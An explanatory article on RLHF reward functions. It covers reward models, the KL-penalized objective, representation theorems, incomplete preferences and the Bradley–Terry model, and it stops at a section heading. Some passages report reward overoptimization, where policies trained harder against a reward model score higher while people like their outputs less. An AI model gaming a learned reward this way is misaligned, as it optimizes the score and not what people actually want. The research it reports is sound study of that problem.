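# Scoring language model outputs with a single reward: what it assumes about human preferences

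## What the reward function is and how it is used

In language model training, a reward function assigns a single real number to each possible response to a prompt. A higher number represents a response that people prefer. Developers use these numbers to adjust the model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. When the numbers come from human judgments, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one of the standard ways to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

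The prompt p is the text the model receives, and the output s is its whole response. The reward function is R(s; p). The language model is a policy, π(s | p), a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here the action is writing s. Because the model samples from this distribution, the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

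R is an assumed ideal that nobody can look up. Lapata, in *Aligning LLMs with human values*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, introduces it with the word "imagine" and only later discusses where it might come from. Developers estimate R by training a network, called the reward model, on judgments by labelers, the people who compare or rate outputs. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number R_θ(s; p), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) made the same distinction in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They could have optimized a known reward function directly, but their tasks depended on human judgment, so they had to learn a model of the reward by asking people.

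The difference between R and a reward model that estimates it matters in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model, optimizing some much more strongly than others, and had labelers compare the resulting summaries with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with lower preference. This can't happen with R itself, by definition, so the error is in the estimate, and more or better data may reduce it. A separate worry is that there is no R to estimate, because people's preferences over outputs lack the structure that a single number requires, and more data would not fix that.

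### Two lectures, one pair of summaries

In Lapata's example, a model has to summarize a news report of a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near San Francisco. Summary s₁ reports the earthquake, minor property damage and no injuries. Summary s₂ says that the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires. Lapata gives s₁ a reward of 1.2 and s₂ a reward of 0.8. Sharma's Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, uses the same two summaries and gives them 8.0 and 1.2. Both lecturers use the numbers as illustrations and don't derive them from data. s₁ scores higher in both cases, but the gap is 0.4 in Lapata's example and 6.8 in Sharma's.

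Suppose policy A produces s₁ 90% of the time and s₂ otherwise, while policy B produces each half the time. A policy's expected reward is the average reward of its outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Under Lapata's scores, policy A's expected reward is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16.

| | Scores from Lapata | Scores from Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Summary s₁ | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Summary s₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
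| Expected reward, policy A (90% s₁) | 1.16 | 7.32 |
| Expected reward, policy B (50% s₁) | 1.00 | 4.60 |

Policy A scores higher in both columns, by 0.16 in one and 2.72 in the other. This must happen with only two possible outputs, because any scores that put s₁ above s₂ give a higher result for whichever policy produces s₁ more often. With three outputs, a different policy can score higher in each column, as a later example will show.

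### The training objective

Training looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[R_θ(s; p)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, as in the table, except that the average now also runs over prompts drawn from a training set. It uses the reward model's score because R is not available. The second term penalizes change from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before reward training. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs that the new policy produces, of log[π(s | p) / π_ref(s | p)]. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the new policy puts high probability on outputs that the old one rarely produced. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty.

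Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from an older and presumably worse model. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Ziegler and colleagues add a third reason. For some of their tasks, they had people judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reward left out part of what people wanted.

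The two policies above show how β works. Let policy B be the reference. The divergence of policy A from it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β = 1, Lapata's scores give policy A a total of 1.16 − 0.37 = 0.79, which is less than the 1.00 that policy B gets for staying put. Sharma's scores give policy A 7.32 − 0.37 = 6.95 against 4.60, and the change is well worth its price. One value of β thus leads to opposite decisions on two sets of scores with the same ranking. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with the problem of scale by normalizing the reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. (The policy that maximizes J exactly has a known formula, which belongs with the question of what the size of a reward means.)

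### One score for the whole output

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but it receives only one reward, at the end. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model scores only entire summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls the setup a "bandit environment", in which a random customer prompt comes in, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. In reinforcement learning, a bandit problem is a single-step decision, where no later state depends on the action.

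Giving each output a single score simplifies the mathematics a good deal but omits some information. The score does not show which sentence was responsible for it, and it reflects what the user does next only so far as labelers considered that when they judged the output. In *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert describes some reward models that instead score each step of a chain of reasoning, mostly for problems with checkable answers. For general preferences, a single score per output is still usual.

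A reward model can also improve outputs without changing the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the output with the highest score.

### From summaries to assistants

OpenAI developed the present setup over about three years. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters and had labelers pick the best of four outputs. They asked for choices because people had found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. For continuing a story in a given style, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

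Stiennon and colleagues switched to larger models, had labelers compare summaries in pairs, and supervised the labelers much more closely. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained only by imitation.

InstructGPT then extended the method from summaries to nearly any prompt a customer might write. About 40 contractors took part, and in each labeling task a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings, under the assumption that the difference between two outputs' scores is the log odds that a labeler chooses the first over the second. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. This is strong evidence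 that optimizing a single score can produce outputs people like better, but weaker evidence that the score has any of the finer mathematical properties assumed of it, because a policy can improve a great deal by optimizing a score that only roughly matches people's preferences.

### How reward models produce scores now

Research papers from 2026 still describe the architecture of those years alongside a newer one, and *RRC* (2026) calls these two mainstream types discriminative and generative. A discriminative reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by a linear head, a set of weights that turns the network's internal state at the end of the output into one number. A generative reward model writes text, often an analysis of the outputs followed by a verdict or a score, though *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also counts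 models whose token probabilities serve as the evaluation. Some judges use a checklist. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge gives credit for each criterion separately. It was trained on the median credits that several frontier models gave to the same outputs.

A judge that reasons before scoring does not always score better. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, using reward models built on one 4-billion-parameter model. They measured performance with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. A plain scalar head scored 0.67 on average, while a judge that reasoned and then wrote a score between 0 and 10 scored 0.59. The best result, 0.71, came from a hybrid in which a scalar head takes the written reasoning as input. This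 suggests that the reasoning helps but that a written score is less accurate than a scalar head's.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is also an uncertain guide to how well it works in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced better policies, at least according to a larger reference model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. *R-Align* (2026) reports something similar for two judges with comparable benchmark results. The policy trained with one of them collapsed in quality while its reward kept rising.

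### What "higher reward tracks what people prefer" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the reward ranks outputs correctly, meaning that for a given prompt, R(s; p) is higher than R(s′; p) exactly when people prefer s to s′. Lapata's and Sharma's scores are equally good in this sense, and so is any other assignment with the same order. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring output. Some benchmarks report how often a reward model scores the preferred output of a pair higher, which measures only ranking.

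People disagree, however, and a score might also have to match how often they do. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If the difference in reward gives the log odds of a choice, then the gap of 0.4 in Lapata's lecture means that about 60 labelers in 100 would choose s₁, and the gap of 6.8 in Sharma's means that 999 in 1,000 would. At most one of the lectures can have the choice rates right. Not every reward model can be checked on this point. Lee and colleagues report the likelihood of labelers' rankings for the models with a scalar head, but not for the judge that writes its score as text.

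Training needs more than a ranking of outputs, because J averages the reward over random outputs. Sharma gives a third summary, s₃, which reports massive damage from the earthquake, three possible ratings, 4.1, 6.6 and 3.2, to show how unsteady human ratings are. All three lie between 1.2 and 8.0, the rewards of the other two summaries, so the ranking doesn't change. But the ratings do change how a policy that always produces s₃ compares with policy B, which produces s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and has an expected reward of 4.6. The s₃ policy is better if s₃ is rated 6.6 and worse if it is rated 4.1 or 3.2. For the averages to be right, people would have to prefer the policy with the higher expected reward, but labelers who compare one output with another are never asked to choose between policies.

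The last claim is that a score of 2 on one prompt means the same as a score of 2 on another. Adding a constant c(p) to every reward for a prompt p changes no rankings or reward differences within that prompt, and it shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine c(p). *InfAlign* (2024) examined 100 outputs for each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an output's score and its rank among the hundred differed from prompt to prompt.

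The per-prompt constant does not affect best-of-n, but it matters when developers use a reward model to pick training data from a pool that spans many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the top-scoring 30% of outputs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference outputs for the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. For all six of the main reward models they tested, the ratings of the selected outputs fell, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The raw scores evidently carried some information about quality across prompts, even in models trained only on pairs, whose training objective does not require it. A model that ranks better does not necessarily carry more of this information. In a second experiment,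 they trained models that differed only in whether they had a training target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the target ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the outputs it selected from the pool had ratings 0.12 points lower.

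## When outputs can be ranked, and when a ranking can be written as numbers

A reward function must at least put outputs in the right order. For some patterns of preference, no choice of numbers can do this.

For one person and one prompt p, s ≽ s′ means that the person finds output s at least as good as output s′. The person prefers s to s′, written s ≻ s′, if s ≽ s′ but not s′ ≽ s. If both hold, the person is indifferent, written s ~ s′. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) compare preferences to the answers on a questionnaire that covers every pair of alternatives. The answers show how the person ranks the alternatives, but not how strongly the person prefers one to another.

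Preferences are complete if, for any two outputs s and s′, at least one of s ≽ s′ and s′ ≽ s holds. They are transitive if s ≽ s′ and s′ ≽ s″ together imply s ≽ s″. A reward function represents the preferences if R(s; p) ≥ R(s′; p) exactly when s ≽ s′. The relation ≥ on real numbers is complete and transitive, so no reward function can represent preferences that lack either property. If preferences over a language model's outputs have both properties, some reward function represents them.

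### The theorem and its proof

The theorem requires the set of possible outputs to be countable, which means that some list s₁, s₂, s₃, … includes every output. An output is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we can list the one-token strings first, then the two-token strings, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token strings, but every string still has a place on the list because only finitely many strings come before it.

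Suppose, then, that a person's preferences over the outputs for p are complete and transitive. The theorem says that some reward function represents them. To prove it, give the k-th output on the list the weight 2^(−k), so that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and their total is at most 1. Then let the reward of s be the total weight of the outputs that are worse than s:

R(s; p) = Σ 2^(−k), over every k for which s ≻ sₖ

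If s ≻ s′, then by transitivity everything worse than s′ is also worse than s, so the sum for s contains every weight in the sum for s′. It also contains the weight of s′, which the sum for s′ leaves out because no output is worse than itself, so R(s; p) > R(s′; p). If s ~ s′, then by transitivity the same outputs are worse than each of them, and the two sums are equal. By completeness, any two outputs satisfy s ≻ s′, s′ ≻ s or s ~ s′, so comparing their rewards always gives the correct preference.

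Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, use almost the same construction, but they also count the outputs exactly as good as s. They explain the idea as measuring size, since the better an alternative is, the larger the set of alternatives below it.

Suppose a person ranks the three earthquake summaries with the accurate s₁ first, the exaggerated s₃ second, and s₂, which is mostly about the weather, last. The formula gives s₁ a reward of 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, s₃ a reward of 0.25 and s₂ a reward of 0. If the list starts with s₂ instead, followed by s₁ and s₃, the rewards become 0.625 for s₁, 0.5 for s₃ and 0 for s₂. The person's preferences are the same, but the gap in reward between s₃ and s₂ has doubled.

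If f is any strictly increasing function, such as f(x) = x³ or f(x) = eˣ, then f(R(s; p)) puts the outputs in the same order as R(s; p) and so represents the same preferences. Conversely, any two reward functions that represent the same preferences differ only by such a transformation, so we can't choose between them using data about order alone. For example, in a simulation in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon generated comparisons from a hidden utility curve and fitted a statistical model to 30 of them. The fitted curve differed somewhat from the hidden one but gave the same preferences.

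The theorem shows that if a person's preferences are complete and transitive, some reward function represents them, so a network has something to approximate. It doesn't give a practical way to find such a function. A string of 100 tokens is around number 10^470 on the list, and no computer could store a weight of 2^(−k) for a k of that size. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network with a fixed number of parameters can come close to any function that represents the person's preferences.

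### Why Debreu needed continuity

Economists first worked out this theory for quantities that vary continuously, such as amounts of goods. No list can contain all the points of a line or a plane, and there completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that a ranking can be written as numbers. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that a finance textbook by Fama and Miller mistakenly claims they do.

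The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order on the plane, which compares two points by their first coordinates and uses the second coordinates only to break ties. For example, (3, 0) beats (2, 100), and (3, 1) beats (3, 0). The order is complete and transitive, but no function u represents it. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof. If u existed, u(a, 2) would be greater than u(a, 1) for every real number a, so the two values would be the ends of an interval. For any b greater than a, u(b, 1) would be greater than u(a, 2), so the intervals for different numbers would not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. This would match every real number with a different fraction, which is impossible because the fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers cannot.

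Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a further condition, continuity, rules such cases out. Preferences are continuous if small enough changes to two points never reverse a strict preference between them. The lexicographic order fails this condition. It puts (3, 1) above (3, 0) but (2.999, 1) below (3, 0), and any reduction in the first coordinate of (3, 1), however small, causes the same reversal.

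A simplified version of the theorem in Dean's notes shows how continuity is used. If x ≻ y, some point on the segment between them must rank strictly between them. Otherwise, every point on the segment would be either at least as good as x or no better than y, and one could keep halving the segment while keeping one end of each kind. The ends would converge to a single point, which by continuity would be both at least as good as x and no better than y, contradicting x ≻ y. Continuity also lets us replace the in-between points with nearby points whose coordinates are fractions. All points with such coordinates can be put in a list, so they have scores. Every other point then gets the smallest number that is at least as high as the score of every listed point ranked at or below it.

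Continuity is one way to guarantee that a countable set of points can separate all the others. Voorneveld and Weibull state the exact condition, which goes back to Jaffray. A complete and transitive preference has a numerical representation if and only if there is a countable set D such that, whenever x ≻ y, D contains two members d and d′ with x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y. The lexicographic order fails this condition because any members of D that separate (a, 2) from (a, 1) must have first coordinate a, so D would need members for every real number a and would be uncountable. The set of all language model outputs is countable, so it can serve as D without assuming continuity.

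Some dictionary-like orders, which use each attribute only to break ties on more important ones, can be written as numbers. Shi, Wang and Zhang prove in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that such an order over several attributes has a numerical representation if and only if every attribute, except possibly the least important, has countably many levels. For example, if outputs are ranked first by a whole-number grade g and then by a real-valued quality h, the score g + arctan(h)/π represents the order. The second term rises with h but stays between −1/2 and 1/2, so it can never make up for a full grade. A single score can therefore give one quality, such as safety, absolute priority over another, such as helpfulness.

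### Two letters and a comma

Whether outputs can be ranked and the ranking written as numbers, then, depends only on completeness and transitivity. Preferences that run in a circle violate transitivity and need separate treatment. Economists contest completeness more than transitivity. Hill (2018) notes that calls to weaken completeness rest partly on psychological realism and partly on doubts about whether a rational person must have complete preferences.

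Suppose a labeler compares two condolence letters. Letter A recalls a fishing trip with the dead man, and letter B offers to look after his children for a few weekends. The labeler reads both carefully and finds neither better. To check whether the letters are equally good, let A⁺ be letter A with a missing comma added. The labeler prefers A⁺ to A. If A and B were equally good, A⁺ would also have to be better than B, because A⁺ ≻ A and A ~ B together imply A⁺ ≻ B. But the comma is too small an improvement to decide between the letters, and the labeler finds neither A⁺ nor B better. So A and B are not equally good. They are incomparable, which means that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds.

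Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if the student could have contributed slightly more to the war, he would still have had no preference.

No reward function can represent the labeler's attitude to the three letters. If R(A; p) = R(B; p), then A⁺ has a higher reward than B, although the labeler doesn't prefer it to B. If the two rewards differ, the function ranks one of the original letters above the other, although the labeler prefers neither.

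The test can mislead, however, because people may fail to notice small differences in quality even when all the letters lie on one scale. Benavoli and colleagues describe a model in which a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold σ. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the letters have utilities of 1.0 for A, 1.6 for A⁺ and 1.3 for B. The person prefers A⁺ to A, since the gap is 0.6, but has no preference between B and either of the others, since both gaps are 0.3. This pattern was supposed to reveal incomparability, yet here all three utilities lie on a single scale.

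A second improvement can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose A⁺⁺ is noticeably better than A⁺, which is noticeably better than A. On a single scale with a fixed threshold σ, the utility of A⁺⁺ is more than 2σ above that of A. The utility of B is at most σ above that of A, since otherwise the person would have preferred B to A. A⁺⁺ is therefore more than σ above B, so the person must prefer A⁺⁺ to B. If the labeler corrects a comma and then a clumsy sentence in one letter, and still finds neither letter better, no single scale with a fixed threshold can explain the labeler's judgments.

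Others would say that one letter is better, or that they are equally good, and that the labeler doesn't know which is the case. Wang calls this view epistemicism and describes it as a minority position. He replies that Sartre's student would have found the choice just as hard if he had known precisely what he could contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. The difficulty was in weighing the two, and more facts about either would not have helped. This reply is persuasive for the student but less so for many ordinary comparisons of outputs. A labeler who can't tell which of two medical answers is better may not know enough to judge. In that case there may well be an R, and a more expert labeler could supply the missing knowledge.

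### Several functions that must agree

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, still the standard one, assumes completeness, meaning that a person can always decide between two alternatives. In 1944, they conceded that one may doubt this assumption. According to Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, they thought a theory without it was possible, with a vector in place of a single utility, but found it more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. Aumann (1962) developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered completeness inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal.

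The simplest replacement is a set of reward functions. The person finds s at least as good as s′ exactly when Rᵢ(s; p) ≥ Rᵢ(s′; p) for every function Rᵢ in the set. If one function scores s higher and another scores s′ higher, the two outputs are incomparable. Two functions are enough for the condolence letters. In the table, R₁ gives most weight to how personal a letter is and R₂ to how much help it offers, and both give a higher score for the comma.

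| | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ + R₂ | 3R₁ + R₂ | R₁ + 3R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Letter A⁺ | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Letter B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

R₁ and R₂ agree that A⁺ is better than A and disagree about B, as they should.

Such a set exists for any transitive preferences, complete or not, as long as each output counts as at least as good as itself. For every output t, let R_t(s; p) be 1 if s ≽ t and 0 otherwise. If s ≽ s′, then by transitivity s ≽ t for every t with s′ ≽ t, so every function scores s at least as high as s′. Conversely, suppose every function scores s at least as high as s′. The function for t = s′ gives s′ a 1, because s′ ≽ s′, so it also gives s a 1, which means s ≽ s′. This construction uses one function per output, far more than most cases need.

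In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) studied the harder problem in which people also have preferences over gambles. According to the abstract of a working-paper version, the usual axioms other than completeness then yield a set of utility functions, provided that the possible prizes form a compact metric space. The set is also unique in a well-defined sense. For example, adding R₁ + R₂ to a set that already contains R₁ and R₂ doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever R₁ and R₂ rank two gambles the same way, so does their sum.

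One could still ask for a single function that does part of the job. Manolo uses the name "Aumann utility" for a function that gives the preferred option a higher number whenever there is a preference, and gives equal numbers when there is indifference, but for which the reverse need not hold. The last three columns of the table are all functions of this kind. They put A⁺ above A every time, but B comes second in one column, last in the next and first in the last. From one such column nobody could tell that the labeler had no preference about B. (Aumann's own results on the subject needed repair: Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a correction with the same title, withdrew one theorem as it stood and restored it under stronger assumptions.)

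The sum of 2^(−k) from the earlier proof also gives an Aumann utility when preferences are incomplete, because the proof that R(s; p) > R(s′; p) whenever s ≻ s′ doesn't use completeness. If the list runs A, A⁺, B, the sum is 0 for A, 1/2 for A⁺ and 0 for B. The formula ranks A⁺ above B and makes A and B equal, but the labeler made neither judgment. A⁺ scores higher than B only because the list includes A, which is worse than A⁺, and includes nothing worse than B.

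Each function in the set has to be a whole judgment of the output, with qualities such as tone and length already weighed against each other in a way the person would accept. The functions should not be scores for the separate qualities. Engineers who work with several objectives often compute the Pareto front, the set of options where any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. Wang points out that two options can both be on the front without being incomparable. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it if one of the objectives is cake, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Two options between which a person is exactly indifferent can also both be on the front.

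A system can learn more than one utility function from choices if the chooser is allowed to keep more than one option. In another simulation, Benavoli and colleagues gave an artificial chooser two utilities and let it keep both options when neither was better on both utilities. It kept only the first of two options with utilities (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), but it kept both when the utilities were (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88). Their model recovered the two utilities from 100 such choices, again up to transformations that preserve the order. The options were points on a line, and the chooser followed the same rule that the model assumed, so the result shows that the method can work in principle but not that it would work on text.

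### What a forced choice can justify

Benavoli and colleagues complain that the usual procedure for language models makes annotators pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the two are incomparable. An annotator who finds them incomparable may pick at random and choose differently on another day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person with reasonable but incomplete preferences will then appear irrational to a system that learns from these choices. A model with only one utility has to count the reversals as errors.

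A button for ties would help only partly, because a tie normally means that the two outputs are equally good. A labeler who used it for the letters would report that A ties with B, A⁺ ties with B, and A⁺ beats A, which no set of scores can satisfy. A separate "cannot say" button would be more informative, especially if labelers also compared slightly improved versions of the same outputs. A disagreement rate alone, such as the 27% among InstructGPT's training labelers, does not show how many pairs were incomparable and how many were merely close or controversial.

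Suppose that labelers always pick A⁺ over A but toss a fair coin whenever one of the two letters is B. With probability 1/4, a labeler's tosses favour A over B and B over A⁺. Since the labeler also picks A⁺ over A, the three choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits them all. Otherwise the choices do form a ranking, but the coin tosses alone determine whether B comes first, second or last, and each position is equally likely.

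Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons from many such labelers, who choose A⁺ over A exactly 100% of the time, and A⁺ over B and B over A exactly 50% of the time. Under InstructGPT's assumption that differences in reward are log odds, and with equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about −0.76 for A, 0 for B and 0.76 for A⁺. These scores imply that 68% of labelers would choose A⁺ over B, when half of them do, and that 82% would choose A⁺ over A, when all of them do. Collecting more data from labelers of the same kind would not correct either figure.

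The most practical reply to the criticism is that a language model has to output something, even if two possible outputs are incomparable. If someone asks for a condolence letter and two drafts are incomparable, the model could give both or ask which kind the user would like, but that response is also an output, and the reward model has to score it against the others.

The reply is right that a single number can lead to an acceptable choice even when preferences are incomplete. If an output has the highest score under any Aumann utility, no other output is better, because a better one would have scored higher. Best-of-n selection needs nothing more. But the reply doesn't show that the highest-scoring output is better than the others. In the table, R₁ + 3R₂ selects letter B and 3R₁ + R₂ selects A⁺, and the labeler accepts either. Manolo makes the corresponding theoretical point that maximizing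 one such function finds a single undominated option, whereas the whole set identifies all of them.

Economists also have a more principled reply, based on the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson and John Hicks. In this theory, preferences summarize what people choose and don't describe their feelings. In Wang's example, a consumer buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges were just as affordable, and this counts as preferring the first bundle. The theory assumes that preferences are complete, so it excludes consumers who can't compare the bundles. If that is all "preference" means, then a labeler who always picks one of two outputs always has a preference, and the criticism no longer seems to apply.

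But while this definition makes the preferences of the labelers with the coin complete, the theorem also requires transitivity, which no definition can supply. One in four of these labelers has circular preferences, and any of them may have different preferences tomorrow. Manolo also notes that the reply depends on whether one reasons from preferences to choices or from choices to preferences. If preferences come first and explain choices, it is natural to allow that people are sometimes undecided.

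A forced choice therefore doesn't justify a ranking by itself. If labelers' choices are the same each time and don't form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), they produce a ranking that a reward function can represent. But that ranking might reflect a habit, such as picking the shorter letter when in doubt, rather than a view about which letter is better.

How much this matters depends on the output. Wang contrasts Sartre's student with someone who can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Tossing a coin is fine for the holiday, but it seems the wrong way for the student to decide between going to war and staying with his mother. Choosing between the condolence letters is more like choosing the holiday, since a family would be glad to receive either. But if a user asks a language model the student's question, one answer may advise him to go and another to stay. A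 reward model may score one slightly higher for reasons no labeler would defend, and a policy trained with a weak penalty would then give the same advice to nearly everyone who asks.

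## From choices between pairs to a score: the Bradley–Terry model

Even if people's preferences over outputs have the structure that a score requires, developers still have to find the score. Most of them estimate it from people's choices between two outputs.

Labelers could score each output directly, but such scores tend to be inconsistent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people often find it far easier to say which output they prefer than to give calibrated scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that comparisons fit naturally into existing statistical models of choice. But a single choice shows only which output a labeler preferred, not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the difference from how often labelers choose each output.

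### A hidden score plus noise

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams. When applied to language models, the model assumes that each output s has a hidden score R(s; p) and that a labeler perceives this score with a random error ε. The labeler chooses s over s′ if R(s; p) + ε is greater than R(s′; p) + ε′. The two errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

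Let d = R(s; p) − R(s′; p). If ε happens to equal x, the labeler chooses s whenever ε′ is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of x, which have density e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), gives

P(s chosen over s′) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−d))) dx

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function σ(d). *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives the same formula in one step from the fact that the difference of two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution.

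The odds of choosing s are then e^d to 1, so the gap in reward is the log odds of the choice. The lectures' gaps of 0.4 and 6.8 correspond to odds of about 1.5 to 1 and 900 to 1, which give the choice rates of 60% and 99.9%. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study in which people judged the moral reasoning of language models, uses the same conversion to plan how many judgments to collect.

The errors set the unit of the score. If labelers' errors were twice as large, every gap between scores would have to double to produce the same choices. The model doesn't specify where the errors come from. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that each labeler judges consistently but with personal biases, so the choice is random only because it depends on which labeler happens to see the pair. They point out that the same formula follows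 if the judgment itself is random. A rate of 60% could therefore mean that six people in ten always choose s, or that everyone chooses s six times in ten.

Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, with Gaussian errors in place of Gumbel ones. The two models give nearly the same predictions for close pairs and differ more for lopsided ones. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C beats A in 1.2% of choices, while Thurstone's model predicts 0.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for Bradley–Terry to its better fit to data and its mathematical convenience.

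### Fitting the scores

Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which a labeler chose s over s′, the loss is

−log σ(R_θ(s; p) − R_θ(s′; p))

and the training algorithm reduces the average of this loss over the dataset.

To take one gradient step by hand, suppose we can adjust the two scores directly, starting from Lapata's values of 1.2 for s₁ and 0.8 for s₂. With these scores, the probability that a labeler chooses s₁ is 0.599. If the labeler does, the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.51. Its derivative is −0.401 for the score of s₁ and +0.401 for the score of s₂, where 0.401 is the predicted probability of the other choice. With a step size of 0.5, the score of s₁ rises to 1.40 and the score of s₂ falls to 0.60. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is now 0.69, and the loss drops to 0.37.

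If the labeler chooses s₂ instead, the loss is 0.91 and the derivatives have size 0.599, because the choice was less expected. One step then moves s₁ down to 0.90 and s₂ up to 1.10, which reverses their order.

If a share q of many labelers choose s₁, the average push on the score gap d is proportional to q(1 − σ(d)) − (1 − q)σ(d) = q − σ(d). Training therefore settles where σ(d) = q. When q is about 0.6, this gap is about 0.4. Each choice of s₁ then pushes the gap up less than each choice of s₂ pushes it down, but more labelers choose s₁, so the pushes cancel.

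In practice, reward models are rarely trained on many labelers' choices between the same two outputs. Sun and colleagues note that N outputs typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each output appears once. The network has to rely on similar texts having similar scores, and a training step on one pair also changes the scores of other outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted gaps between scores still approach the true ones as the data grow. The proof assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward varies smoothly with the text's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), and that choice rates are seldom close to 0 or 1.

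Choice rates near 0% or 100% are a problem because they barely constrain the gap between two scores. At a choice rate of 60%, a drop of 0.1 percentage points lowers the gap by 0.004. At the 99.9% implied by Sharma's scores, the same drop lowers it by about 0.6, from 6.8 to about 6.2. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward.

### What the model requires of three outputs

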